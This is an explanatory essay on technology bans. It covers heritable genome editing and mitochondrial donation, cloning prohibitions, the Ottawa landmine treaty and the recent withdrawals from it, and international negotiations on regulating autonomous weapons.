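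CRISPR, which made editing cheap after 2012, uses a short strand of RNA to guide a protein called Cas9 to a matching stretch of DNA. Cas9 cuts both strands, and the cell rejoins the ends, often losing or adding a few letters. Human embryos are bad at this repair. According to Columbia University's *Study Shows Limits of “Precise” Gene Editing in Human Embryos*, embryos lost large sections of chromosomes, and sometimes whole ones, when Dieter Egli's laboratory there tried CRISPR on them. A newer tool, the base editor, chemically changes one letter into another and cuts only one strand.

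Both tools can also change DNA at places that resemble the target. These off-target changes may do nothing, or they may disable a gene that the child needs. The other main risk is mosaicism, where only some of the embryo's cells carry the edit. A fertilised egg copies its DNA within hours, which leaves it with four copies of the gene. If the editor acts after that and changes only some of the copies, the egg's daughter cells can differ.

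Mosaicism also makes mistakes hard to find. Suppose that a fifth of an embryo's cells carry a harmful change, and an embryologist removes five cells for testing. If the cells are well mixed, the chance of missing the change is

(4 ÷ 5)⁵ ≈ 0.33,

or about one in three. In practice the embryologist takes cells from the outer layer, which becomes the placenta, and these may differ from the cells that become the child.

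### Why the Oviedo Convention forbids heritable changes

Article 13 of the convention allows people to modify the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, which excludes enhancement. It also bans interventions that aim "to introduce any modification in the genome of any descendants", as quoted in Digital Watch's *Council of Europe’s Bioethics Committee issues conclusions on genome editing technologies* (2021). This second ban applies even when parents want to spare a child a fatal disease.

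The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997) gives the drafters' reasons. They expected great benefits from genetics but thought that misuse could endanger "the species itself". Their "ultimate fear" was that somebody would deliberately produce individuals or whole groups with chosen characteristics. The commentary on Article 13 does not discuss failed edits or the consent of people not yet born. In 1997, heritable editing was too remote for anyone to measure its failure rate.

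Because the ban depends on the aim, it allows some related activities. Doctors may give a patient chemotherapy that damages sperm as a side effect. Scientists may modify eggs or sperm in the laboratory if an ethics body approves and nobody uses them to make a child. Doctors may also test embryos for serious disease. The drafters feared that people would choose their children's characteristics, but that fear did not extend to choosing among embryos on medical grounds.

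About 30 countries have ratified the convention. Britain never signed it, partly because its rules on embryo research were more permissive, and Germany stayed out partly because critics thought the convention's protections too weak. The Council of Europe's bioethics committee re-examined Article 13 after CRISPR appeared and concluded in June 2021 that the conditions for changing the text "were not met". It later clarified how the article applies to research, and the Council of Europe confirmed that nobody may use edited embryos, eggs or sperm for procreation.

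### Cloning bans after Dolly

To make Dolly, scientists at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh took the nucleus of a cell from an adult sheep's udder and put it into an egg whose own nucleus they had removed. They did this 277 times and got one lamb. If the method had failed as often in people, it would have caused many miscarriages and perhaps some severe birth defects.

American and European officials gave different reasons for stopping human cloning. President Clinton barred federal funding for it within days of the news about Dolly the sheep, and in June 1997 his bioethics commission recommended a law against cloning a child because the procedure was unsafe. The commission wanted the law to expire after three to five years so that Congress would have to review the evidence. In January 1998 the Council of Europe opened a protocol that banned the cloning of human beings with no end date.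 Its preamble states that deliberately creating genetically identical people treats them as instruments and offends human dignity, an objection that would apply even if cloning became safe.

American politicians agreed in opposing the cloning of babies, but Congress did not pass a ban because they disagreed about cloning embryos for research. Some scientists wanted to create cloned embryos and grow them for a few days to obtain stem cells. The House of Representatives voted in 2001 and 2003 to ban cloning for any purpose, but supporters of the research would not accept the bill, and the Senate never passed it. Several states passed their own bans.

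Britain was one of the most closely regulated countries in the world, but its law on embryo research dated from 1990, before Dolly. The law defined an embryo by reference to fertilisation, and a cloned egg is never fertilised. In November 2001 a judge ruled that cloned embryos therefore fell outside the law, which briefly left cloning unregulated. Within three weeks Parliament passed an emergency ban on placing cloned embryos in a woman, and higher courts later overturned the ruling.

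The dispute over research also ended the attempt at a world treaty. In 2001 France and Germany proposed one at the United Nations that would ban only the cloning of babies, a practice nearly every government opposed. The United States, Costa Rica and others insisted that it also ban cloning for research. In November 2003 a UN committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the negotiations. In March 2005 the General Assembly settled for a declaration asking states to prohibit all forms of human cloning that are "incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". The declaration is not binding, and governments disagree about what it covers. Only 84 voted for it, with 34 against and 37 abstaining. Supporters of a wide cloning ban preferred no treaty to a narrow one, unlike the Vienna negotiators, who had kept their laser ban narrow to get it adopted.

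Nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned child. The bans may partly explain this, but cloning also remains inefficient in primates, and few people have a strong reason to want it.

### The American funding rider

No US statute makes heritable editing a crime, but since December 2015 Congress has attached a condition, known as a rider, to funding for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must clear any trial of a new biological product in people. Normally, a sponsor may begin a trial 30 days after the FDA receives its application, unless the agency objects. The rider forbids the FDA to acknowledge an application for research in which an embryo is "intentionally created or modified to include a heritable genetic modification". The law treats such an application as never received, so the 30 days never start.

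This is close to what happened to genetically modified crops in Europe, where companies could apply for approval but nobody would grant it. The American ban is stricter in one respect, because the regulator is not allowed to read the evidence. It is also less permanent, since it lapses unless Congress renews it with each year's funding. A renewable ban could let lawmakers learn during the pause, as Fisher's argument for waiting requires, but they have forbidden the agency best placed to learn to examine the evidence.

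The rider also covers mitochondrial donation, although the technique does not edit any gene. In 2016 John Zhang, a New York doctor, announced that a baby had been born through a form of the technique. His team had made the embryo in New York and transferred it to the mother in Mexico. In 2017 the FDA told him to stop marketing the procedure. The rider applies only to trials, so privately funded laboratory research on embryos remains legal in much of the country.

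### A survey of 106 countries

Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues published the fullest count of national rules in 2020, in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*. They looked for statutes, regulations, guidelines, professional codes and treaties in 106 countries and found relevant documents in 96. They classified each country separately for editing embryos in the laboratory and for using edited embryos to start a pregnancy.

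| Policy in the 96 countries | Laboratory research | Starting a pregnancy |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 23 (4 with exceptions) | 75 (5 with exceptions) |
| Explicitly permitted | 11 | 0 |
| Unclear, or no policy on the point | 62 | 21 |

Seventy-eight per cent of the countries with relevant documents prohibited heritable editing, and none explicitly allowed it. The rules on research were much less settled. An earlier survey of 39 countries, summarised in *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies*, found bans in 29 and classed nine others as ambiguous. The larger survey made the global prohibition look firmer, partly because it covered more countries and distinguished research from reproduction.

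The count shows what the documents contain but little about how well anyone enforces them. Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn (2021) told a critic in *Response to Levrier re* that they had classified the texts as written and had not tried to predict how courts might reinterpret them. A guideline with no criminal penalty counts as much in such a total as a statute with prison terms. Two of the four surveyors worked for the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against heritable editing, but readers can check each classification in the published tables.

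The rules have changed slightly since 2020. South Africa's 2024 research guidelines set conditions for heritable editing research, but lawyers there disagree about whether a statute forbids it.

### He Jiankui's experiment

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited with CRISPR. He had tried to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV but their mother did not, and doctors could already prevent infection in such cases by washing the sperm. The girls therefore gained at most some protection against catching the virus later in life. The data he showed at a conference in Hong Kong suggested that he had not reproduced the natural mutation that protects some people, that one twin still had a working copy of the gene, and that the edits probably differed between cells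 in the same embryo.

The conference's organisers said the risks were too great for clinical trials. According to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, they also thought it was time to define a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards such trials. Other prominent scientists, including Emmanuelle Charpentier, one of CRISPR's inventors, called for a moratorium on heritable uses but wanted laboratory research to continue.

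China's 2003 rules already forbade using genetically altered embryos for reproduction but carried no criminal penalty, so prosecutors charged He Jiankui with practising medicine illegally. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court found that he and two colleagues had forged ethics documents and deceived doctors into implanting the embryos. It sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000 at the time. The court also disclosed that a third edited baby had been born.

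A year later China amended its criminal code. Since March 2021, anyone who implants an edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal can go to prison for up to three years if the circumstances are serious, and for three to seven years if they are especially serious. He Jiankui had been charged with practising medicine without a licence. The new offence covers the implantation itself, so it would apply to a fully qualified doctor too.

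The Chinese authorities acted on He's experiment after he and journalists had made it public. An edited child looks like any other, and a doctor who wanted no attention might never be caught. The equipment is also ordinary. Hank Greely, a law professor at Stanford, told reporters in 2026 that a clinic capable of such work might cost only a few million dollars, and warned that rushing would likely lead to the birth of a sick child (*人类胚胎首次实现精准基因编辑，批评者担心引发商业化热潮*, 中国科学报 [*China Science Daily*], 2026). In the terms of the worked comparison of bans and permits, a ban on heritable editing can be broken in secret at little expense. Doing so has been harder so far because patients must be recruited, several specialists must cooperate, and most of those specialists want careers afterwards.

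### Mitochondrial donation in Britain

Almost all of a person's roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes are in the cell nucleus. Mitochondria, the small structures that supply the cell with energy, have their own DNA with 37 genes, which children inherit only from their mothers. About one person in 5,000 is born with a disease caused by faults in mitochondrial DNA. These diseases can cause blindness, heart failure or death in childhood, and they have few treatments and no cure.

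Some women carry a mixture of healthy and faulty mitochondrial DNA. The proportion varies between their eggs, so a clinic can test embryos and choose one with little faulty DNA. This does not help a woman whose mitochondrial DNA is all faulty, because all her eggs carry the fault. She could use a donor's egg, adopt or have no children, but until recently she could have a healthy child who was genetically her own only by luck.

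The British technique, pronuclear transfer, begins with two fertilised eggs, one from the patient and one from a donor with healthy mitochondria. About eight to thirteen hours after injecting the sperm, an embryologist removes the two packets of parental DNA from the patient's egg. The embryologist then discards the equivalent packets from the donor's egg and replaces them with those from the patient's egg. The child gets nuclear genes from the intended parents and nearly all of its mitochondria from the donor, though a few of the mother's mitochondria move across with the packets.

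Parliament approved the technique in February 2015, by 382 votes to 128 in the Commons, after several scientific reviews and public consultations. It gave the decision on each case to the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which has licensed fertility clinics since 1991. A committee makes these decisions, and the clinic needs a licence and an embryologist approved to perform the transfer. HFEA (2025) reported 35 approvals by 1 July 2025, all for families with no other options.

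Newcastle's fertility clinic published its first birth results that month. *Mitochondrial Donation and PGT to Reduce Risk of Mitochondrial DNA Disease* (Hyslop, Blakely and colleagues, 2025) reports that of 25 women who had eggs collected, 22 had them injected with sperm and 19 had the transfer. Eight women became pregnant. By publication, seven had given birth to eight babies, including twins, and one was still pregnant. Five babies had no detectable faulty mitochondrial DNA in their blood at birth, and the other three had 5, 12 and 16 per cent. When the clinic tests embryos for other patients, it prefers those below 30 per cent.

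All eight children were healthy at birth and developing normally, according to *Mitochondrial Donation within a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease* (McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues, 2025). One child later had an irregular heartbeat and high blood fats, which doctors treated, and another had a form of infant epilepsy that went away on its own. Eight children are too few to show whether the procedure contributed to either child's problems. The mother's leftover mitochondria may also multiply. They took over in about a fifth of stem cell lines grown from such embryos, and in a separate group of six children born after a related procedure for infertility, they made up 40 to 60 per cent of one child's mitochondria. The Newcastle doctors could test only blood and urine, which may not reflect the level in the heart or brain.

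The results reached the public slowly. Biopolitical Times' *UK Researchers Announce Eight Babies Born Through Three-Person IVF, but Questions Remain* pointed out that in 2023 the public had learned only of an unspecified number of births. The criticism is fair, because the programme's main justification, apart from helping the families, is that others can learn from it. The clinic had to protect the privacy of very few, identifiable families, but it could have published totals earlier.

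### Why Britain licensed one heritable change and banned another

The same British law that permits mitochondrial donation forbids clinics to implant an embryo whose nuclear DNA somebody has edited. Differences in national culture cannot explain this, and neither can heritability. A girl born after mitochondrial donation will pass the donor's mitochondria to her children, and four of the eight babies are girls. (American scientific advisers had suggested in 2016 starting with male embryos only, because men do not pass mitochondria on.)

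The Department of Health accepted in 2014 that the technique changed the germ line, but it adopted a working definition of genetic modification that covered only nuclear DNA and so excluded the technique. Robert Winston, a well-known fertility doctor, replied that the technique obviously was genetic modification and that the government would do better to admit it.

Safety does not clearly separate the two cases either. Parliament permitted the British procedure before any child had been born from it. But laboratory tests of the procedure had gone reasonably well, while the first published attempt to edit human embryos with CRISPR, which Chinese scientists reported in April 2015, mostly failed. The need for the British procedure was also clearer, because women whose mitochondria are all faulty cannot avoid passing on the disease by choosing among their embryos, as most couples at risk of passing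 on a nuclear disease can. The few couples who cannot include those in which both parents have cystic fibrosis.

The boundary probably mattered at least as much. Mitochondrial DNA has almost no effect on the traits people worry about in designer babies, and the procedure replaces it whole, so nobody chooses individual DNA letters. Parliament could permit one procedure for one group of diseases without giving the HFEA any power to approve changes to height or intelligence. The nucleus has no such natural boundary, because the technique that repairs a fatal mutation there can also alter any other gene.

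Britain also had a regulator that MPs trusted. A country without one would have had to create one or rely on doctors. According to *Current state of the art in the transmission of mitochondrial DNA*, a 2026 review, only Britain and Australia regulate pronuclear transfer by law. By the time the Newcastle clinic wrote up its results, the HFEA had approved all 32 of the clinic's applications that it had decided, so its system clearly permits the treatment rather than banning it in disguise. The system resembles the policy Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend, in which the regulator limits how fast an activity grows while evidence comes in.

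### Startups and a call for ten more years

In May 2025 three bodies representing scientists and companies that work on cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. Most of their members had invested in the same tools to develop treatments for body cells, and a scandal over a baby injured by heritable editing would probably harm that work.

By the end of 2025 at least three American startups, Preventive, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, were working towards editing embryos. Preventive had raised about $30 million from backers including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. It promised to publish its research even if it concluded that editing could not be made safe. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had also looked for countries where it could work legally, since the American rule applies only within the United States.

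Egli's laboratory posted its results in June 2026 in *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations* (Jerabek, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The team used base editors on PCSK9, a gene that affects cholesterol, and on two genes for fetal haemoglobin. They chose these genes because they were already well studied, and the embryos carried no disease. Other researchers had used base editors on human embryos before, but this study's comparison with CRISPR was unusually direct.

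| Test | Result with the base editor |
|---|---|
| Cells with both copies of PCSK9 edited, when the team injected the editor as a protein | 47 of 77 (61 per cent) |
| Cells with damage to the two target chromosomes | 0 of 117 |
| Embryos with a mixture of edited and unedited cells | 7 of the 9 examined |
| Off-target changes with the haemoglobin guide | 11 of the 14 suspected sites |
| Off-target changes with the PCSK9 guide | 1 site, in under 1 per cent of the DNA read |
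| Embryos that got past the first few divisions when the team injected the editor as RNA | 0 of 19 |

With CRISPR, by contrast, the team found 25 chromosome breaks at the target sites in 23 cells. The base editor therefore seemed to remove the worst known problem, but mosaicism remained. Off-target damage depended heavily on the guide. At the worst off-target site, the haemoglobin guide changed about 37 per cent of the DNA, nearly as much as at the intended target. About a third of the embryos that received the editor as a protein developed for several days, but none that received it as RNA did. The reason for this difference is unknown.

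The version that *Nature* published on 9 September was less reassuring. Columbia University reports that some experiments produced the intended edit in every cell, but that large deletions also occurred, though far less often than with CRISPR. The preprint's title ended with the words "without chromosomal alterations", which are missing from the published title given by AZoLifeSciences' *Human Embryos Repair Single-Strand DNA Damage Reliably but Fail at Double-Strand Breaks* (2026). Lawmakers who had changed a law in June because of the preprint would have relied on a finding that no longer held three months later. Egli concludes that the technique is not yet safe to use in a clinic.

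### The arguments over lifting the bans

Supporters of editing point first to couples whom embryo testing cannot help, and then to a larger group whom it helps poorly. Testing can only sort the embryos a couple already has, and many couples have none that are both healthy and likely to survive. Jerabek and colleagues suggest that repairing some of the rejected embryos could give such couples more chances. Egli also argues that correcting a mutation in one cell would be far more efficient than correcting it in billions of cells after the disease has appeared. A successful correction would also spare the next generation, whereas patients treated with today's gene therapies can still pass on their mutations, as KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* points out.

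Fyodor Urnov, who develops gene-editing treatments at Berkeley, thinks there is almost no medical case for editing embryos, because IVF with embryo testing already prevents most inherited disease. He expects the preprint mainly to increase enthusiasm for designer babies. Krishanu Saha, a biomedical engineer at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, said he found it "hard to think about a scenario where this is medicine" (Dattaro (2026), in *Experts call human-embryo-editing study a ‘gateway’ to ethically questionable uses*). The strength of this objection depends on figures that nobody has measured well, especially how many couples have no usable embryo after testing but would have had one with editing.

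Some supporters point to a much larger benefit. Geneticists have calculated that editing several genes at once could greatly reduce heart disease and other common illnesses in people born from edited embryos. If that worked, the value of editing would no longer depend on a few couples. But the calculations assume that scientists know which variants cause disease and what else those variants do. Each additional edit to an embryo also raises the chance of an off-target change.

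In 2020 an international commission of scientific academies proposed a middle course. It would limit the first uses to serious diseases caused by a single gene, in couples with poor alternatives or none, and would let clinics change the faulty gene only to a version already common in healthy people. Neither of Egli's edits would have qualified. In 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) published a framework that included registries of trials and a confidential way to report malpractice. The framework was due for review after three years, but no assessment had appeared by the end of 2025, according to *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework*.

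A ban on embryo editing alone does not stop parents from trying to choose traits such as intelligence, because companies already sell a legal alternative, embryo selection. Nucleus Genomics, an American firm, offers to predict the height and intelligence of embryos. Selection is weaker than editing because parents can choose only from the embryos they have. The firm's founder, Kian Sadeghi, told reporters in 2026 that embryo editing would be a natural addition to the business, though not soon.

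### The lawmakers' reasons and what each implies

Safety is in principle the easiest to satisfy of the four reasons people usually give for these bans. It dominated the American commission's advice on cloning in 1997 and scientists' statements after the He case. A lawmaker who relies on safety alone should want a moratorium that ends when the evidence is good enough. But some of that evidence can come only from children born through these techniques. Experiments on embryos and monkeys can show whether an edit reaches every cell, but not whether a person who carries it will be healthy at sixty. A moratorium gives researchers time to improve the first attempt, but they cannot get the remaining evidence without making one. Britain accepted this for mitochondrial disease.

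An embryo's inability to consent need not rule out heritable editing, since parents and doctors regularly make serious decisions for infants. The Oviedo Convention allows research on people who cannot consent if it may benefit them directly, no comparable alternative exists and the risk is proportionate. Applied to embryos, those conditions would permit an edit against a fatal disease and forbid a risky edit for height. Descendants are a harder case, though a grandchild is unlikely to object to having been spared Huntington's disease. The objection about consent is stronger when an edit goes wrong, because the person harmed might otherwise have had a healthy life, whereas a person born from a selected embryo would otherwise not have existed.

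Every child has several dozen mutations that neither parent had, so the human genome changes even without editing. This weakens the common dignity argument that the genome should be left as it is. A better version of the argument objects to one person designing another, even if the edit is perfectly safe. It applies most clearly to cloning, where somebody decides in advance that a child will have a particular person's genes. It is less convincing against parents whose only concern about their child's genes is removing a disease.

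The Oviedo drafters gave fear of eugenics as their reason, and this argument becomes stronger as editing becomes safer, because more people would then want it. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people in the twentieth century, and Nazi Germany about 400,000. The comparison is imperfect, because those governments took choices away from people and today's companies offer them more. Critics worry instead that rich families would buy advantages and that others would feel obliged to follow. But this argument supports a ban on enhancement, which the first half of Article 13 already contains. Justifying the second half requires believing that regulators could not enforce a distinction between treatment and enhancement. The PCSK9 gene shows why somebody might believe this. Switching it off in a healthy embryo would lower the child's risk of heart disease, and a lawyer could describe that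 as prevention or as an improvement on normal health.

In 1997, the Europeans therefore acted mainly out of fear of eugenics and concern for human dignity. Safety became the usual public argument only once the technique was real. There is little written explanation for the American rider, but a condition that Congress must renew every year suits a temporary worry better than a principle. While editing remains dangerous, people with any of these concerns can vote for the same ban. If it became safe, they would disagree about whether to keep the ban, and the American one would be easier to change. It would end if Congress left one paragraph out of a spending bill, while a European government that wanted to license a single edit against a fatal disease would have to persuade the other parties to amend the convention, or leave it.

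## Landmines and autonomous weapons, 1997 to 2026

Armies could give up blinding lasers easily because hardly any had bought them, but almost every army had anti-personnel mines. These mines are small explosive charges that go off when somebody steps on them or catches a tripwire. A mine costs a few dollars, makes a field dangerous for infantry to cross, and needs no operator. It also keeps working after the war, when most of the people crossing the field are farmers and their families.

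### A treaty outside the consensus forum

The review conference that had deadlocked in Vienna agreed in May 1996 on rules for mines that fell short of a ban. By then, according to Goldblat, more than 30 governments, including the American one, had said they wanted a total ban, but a single government could block a decision at the conference. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited them to negotiate a ban and return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign it. Only governments that accepted the aim of a complete ban could take full part in the negotiations. They settled the text in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that let a two-thirds majority decide.

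In Oslo, the United States asked for an exception for Korea, a nine-year delay, a right to withdraw in wartime, and permission to keep the anti-personnel mines that it scatters among anti-tank mines to stop soldiers from removing them. The other delegations would have had to bargain under a consensus rule, but the Oslo talks had no such rule, and they refused. The United States stayed out of the treaty, as did Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and both Koreas. In December 1997, 122 governments signed the Ottawa Treaty, which came into force in March 1999.

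The Ottawa treaty bans the use, development, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines. Each party has four years to destroy its stocks and ten years to clear its minefields, though the other parties can extend the second deadline. The 1996 rules had covered mines "primarily designed" to explode when a person comes near. The treaty dropped "primarily", so an army cannot keep such a mine by claiming it has another main purpose. Anti-tank mines remain legal, as do charges that a soldier sets off by remote control.

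Parties report on their stocks every year, but the treaty has no inspection body. Campaigners do much of the checking through the *Landmine Monitor*, an annual survey of who makes, lays and clears mines. They can do this because mines leave physical evidence in the ground and hospitals treat the people they injure.

### Stockpiles, trade and casualties

Parties to the treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stored mines. World stocks fell from about 160 million in 1999 to fewer than 50 million, and Russia holds the largest share. More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines, but by the 2010s only about a dozen still did or kept the right to. Open trade between governments had nearly stopped by the time the treaty came into force, and it remained rare until the United States sent mines to Ukraine in late 2024. American forces laid hardly any in the three decades after the 1991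 Gulf War. Countries outside the treaty therefore changed their behaviour too, though some had not fought the kind of war where mines are useful.

Recorded casualties fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013, then rose again as wars spread in Syria, Yemen and elsewhere. In 2025 mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured 6,929 people, about 84 per cent of them civilians, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), from the mine-clearance charity MAG, reports a 10 per cent increase over 2024. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes part of the toll to new use, production and acquisition of mines.

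These totals are a poor measure of the treaty's effect. They include victims of unexploded bombs and shells, and of mines laid decades ago, which a ban on laying mines does not remove. About half of the 2025 casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which had joined the treaty. MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) records that clearance teams made 163 square kilometres safe and destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines in 2025, but at least 65 countries and territories still have mined land or suspect that they do.

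### Five countries leave

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty because the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown. Two weeks later Finland announced that it also intended to leave. All five parliaments approved withdrawal by large majorities. The five countries cited the "security situation in our region", according to ABC News.

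A party that wants to leave the treaty must notify the United Nations and explain its reasons, and it remains bound for another six months. The three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. These five were the first countries to withdraw. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined around the same time, and the treaty now has 162 parties.

Ukraine could not leave in this way, because if a country is at war when the six months end, its withdrawal takes effect only after the war. In July 2025 Ukraine instead told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and its parties promise never to use mines "under any circumstances". The *Landmine Monitor* has found that Ukraine is using them. Russia is using them on a far larger scale, but this does not break the treaty because Russia never joined.

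### Did the mine ban fail?

The five countries that left had joined between 2003 and 2012, when few people in Europe expected a Russian invasion. Finland resisted joining the longest because it had a long border to defend and relatively few soldiers. After joining, it destroyed about a million mines, then left less than four years after Russia began its full-scale attack on Ukraine. None of the five argued that mines had become less cruel. They left because they thought the ban, which had done little to weaken their security when they joined, now put it at serious risk.

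Opinions about the military value of mines had also changed. A 1996 Red Cross study of 26 conflicts found that anti-personnel mines had rarely, if ever, decided the result. In 2023, dense Russian minefields did much to stop Ukraine's counter-offensive. The minefields blocked vehicles mainly with anti-tank mines, which Finland and Poland had always been free to use, but anti-personnel mines made clearing a path slower and deadlier.

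The treaty's design added to the strain. The St Petersburg Declaration and the Geneva Protocol were largely reciprocal, but the Ottawa Treaty binds a country even against an invader who uses mines freely. A reciprocal ban would have let parties keep stockpiles for retaliation, and millions more mines would exist today. But under the stricter rule, a government that fears invasion and wants mines for its defence can legally have them only by leaving the treaty.

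Norway also borders Russia but has stayed in the treaty, as have more than 150 other countries, though most of them face no comparable threat. The ban was never likely to hold equally well everywhere. It did not need to last forever to be worthwhile, because mines that were never laid in the 2000s cannot injure anyone now. The countries that left also have to rebuild the stockpiles they destroyed, and officials in Finland and Lithuania said in 2025 that production would begin in 2026. On balance, the treaty worked for governments that did not expect to be invaded, but several that did have left.

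### What counts as an autonomous weapon

A landmine is a simple autonomous weapon, since the soldier who lays it does not choose who will step on it or when. More advanced autonomous weapons use cameras, radar and software to find their own targets. In 2013, governments agreed to discuss these weapons under the same convention that produced the laser protocol. Since then, they have not agreed on which weapons count as autonomous.

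In September 2026 a group of government experts adopted a working description of autonomous weapons, which covers a weapon that, together with its technology, can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention and may cause death. It excludes attacks in which the person planning or carrying them out chooses the particular target and the moment, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report. The description therefore excludes a heat-seeking missile fired at an aircraft the pilot has picked out, but includes a drone that searches a valley and attacks any tank it recognises. A harder case is a drone whose operator marks a truck and then loses the radio link, because the drone completes the attack alone and may hit a similar truck instead.

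Governments tend to prefer definitions that spare their own programmes. In 2018 China proposed one that covered only weapons with several extreme properties, including that nobody could stop them once they had started. Militaries have little use for such weapons, so China could support a ban on their use without giving up anything it wanted. The American definition is much broader, but it comes from a Pentagon directive that permits autonomous weapons. Senior officials must approve most kinds before development and again before deployment, and designers must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is a permit-and-mitigate regime in which the military reviews its own proposals.

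### Military value and the problem of seeing who decides

Electronic jamming is the most immediate reason for making weapons autonomous. An ordinary attack drone depends on a radio link, and both sides in Ukraine have become good at cutting it. If software can steer the drone for the last few hundred metres, jamming no longer protects the target. Autonomy also lets one person direct many drones, and autonomous weapons can react to incoming missiles faster than a human can. Warships have had guns with an automatic mode for shooting down missiles since around 1980.

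Activists think armed drones have already struck targets independently in a few war zones, but no army has deployed them widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Campaigners for a pre-emptive ban therefore still have some time, but less than in 2015, when Human Rights Watch wrote that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. That year, more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers warned that such weapons would need no costly or rare materials and would become the "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". This is a reason to act early, but also to expect cheating, because inspectors would have no scarce material like plutonium to track.

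A drone that waits for an operator to approve its target can have the same hardware as one that attacks without approval, and an engineer can turn the first into the second with a software update. Nobody who watches the attack or examines the wreckage can easily tell which kind of drone was used. An army could keep tamper-proof records of each decision, but it would have to show them to outsiders, and the records would reveal how its weapons find targets.

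Even an honest record may prove little. Suppose one operator supervises 50 drones and each proposes a target every ten minutes. The operator has

(10 × 60) ÷ 50 = 12 seconds

for each decision, with no breaks. A human approves every attack, but mostly by trusting the machine. A rule that requires a person to press the button is easy to write and does not guarantee any real judgment.

### Ban some, regulate the rest

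The campaign against autonomous weapons began by demanding a complete ban. In its 2015 memorandum, Human Rights Watch called for a prohibition on all weapons that select and attack targets without "meaningful human control". To answer the objection that a ban would hinder dual-use research, it limited the ban on development to technology that could be used only in such weapons or was explicitly intended for them. This limit would protect work on self-driving cars, but it would also allow most of the research needed for autonomous weapons, because software that recognises people or follows a vehicle has many other uses.

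In 2021 the Red Cross proposed rules that campaigners and many governments now support in some form. The rules would ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects their users cannot adequately predict. They would regulate all other autonomous weapons by limiting the types of target and the area, duration and scale of an attack, and by requiring a human supervisor who can switch the weapon off. Like the laser protocol, the proposal combines a narrow ban with conditions for everything else.

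The ban on unpredictable weapons should be the easier part, because the laws of war already forbid weapons that nobody can aim at a particular military target, and commanders do not want weapons that might attack their own troops. But it is difficult to agree on how predictable a weapon must be, especially if it runs on software that has learned from examples and may fail in unfamiliar surroundings.

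The argument for sparing people from autonomous attack is partly moral, because many people find it repugnant for a machine to decide that somebody should die, however accurate the machine is. The practical argument is that a soldier who is surrendering or badly wounded is no longer a lawful target, and recognising this takes judgment about behaviour, whereas a tank is usually a military object whatever its crew intend. But an autonomous weapon that destroys a tank also kills its crew, so the rule would protect infantry but not soldiers inside vehicles.

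The United States replies that autonomy can make attacks more accurate and so protect civilians. A drone that recognises a rocket launcher may well do less damage than the artillery barrage an army would otherwise fire. Whether it does depends on how often the software is wrong and how many more attacks commanders order once each one costs less. There is little public evidence on either. The argument is much stronger for weapons that target equipment than for those that target individuals.

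### From the first meetings to Geneva

Informal meetings of experts on autonomous weapons began in 2014, and a formal group followed in 2017. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven general principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons. Governments at the 2021 review conference could not agree to negotiate a treaty. In 2023 they asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The group's Dutch chairman spent the next three years revising a draft with its members.

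The group finished in September 2026. Its text calls for responsible human command, suitable limits on the targets, area and duration of an attack, a way to deactivate the weapon where feasible, and precautions against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's judgment too readily. It also states that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. The Red Cross objected that the text mostly confirmed existing principles. The final version omits a ban on unpredictable weapons, which had broad support, and a ban on targeting people.

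Estimates of support for a treaty vary with what people count. Automated Decision Research, which works with the campaign, lists 130 states that have at some time favoured binding rules, but only 76 that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count midway through the November conference. On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5 to urge members of the convention to begin negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China was among nine that abstained. In 2024 only Russia, North Korea and Belarus opposed a milder resolution.

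The General Assembly can only make recommendations. The convention can adopt new law, but only if all 128 members agree. The members met in Geneva on 16 November with incompatible proposals, which 日本時事新聞 compares.

| Proposal | Result | Timetable | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
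| Proposal in a conference paper | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Decision adopted | Document whose legal status remains open | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

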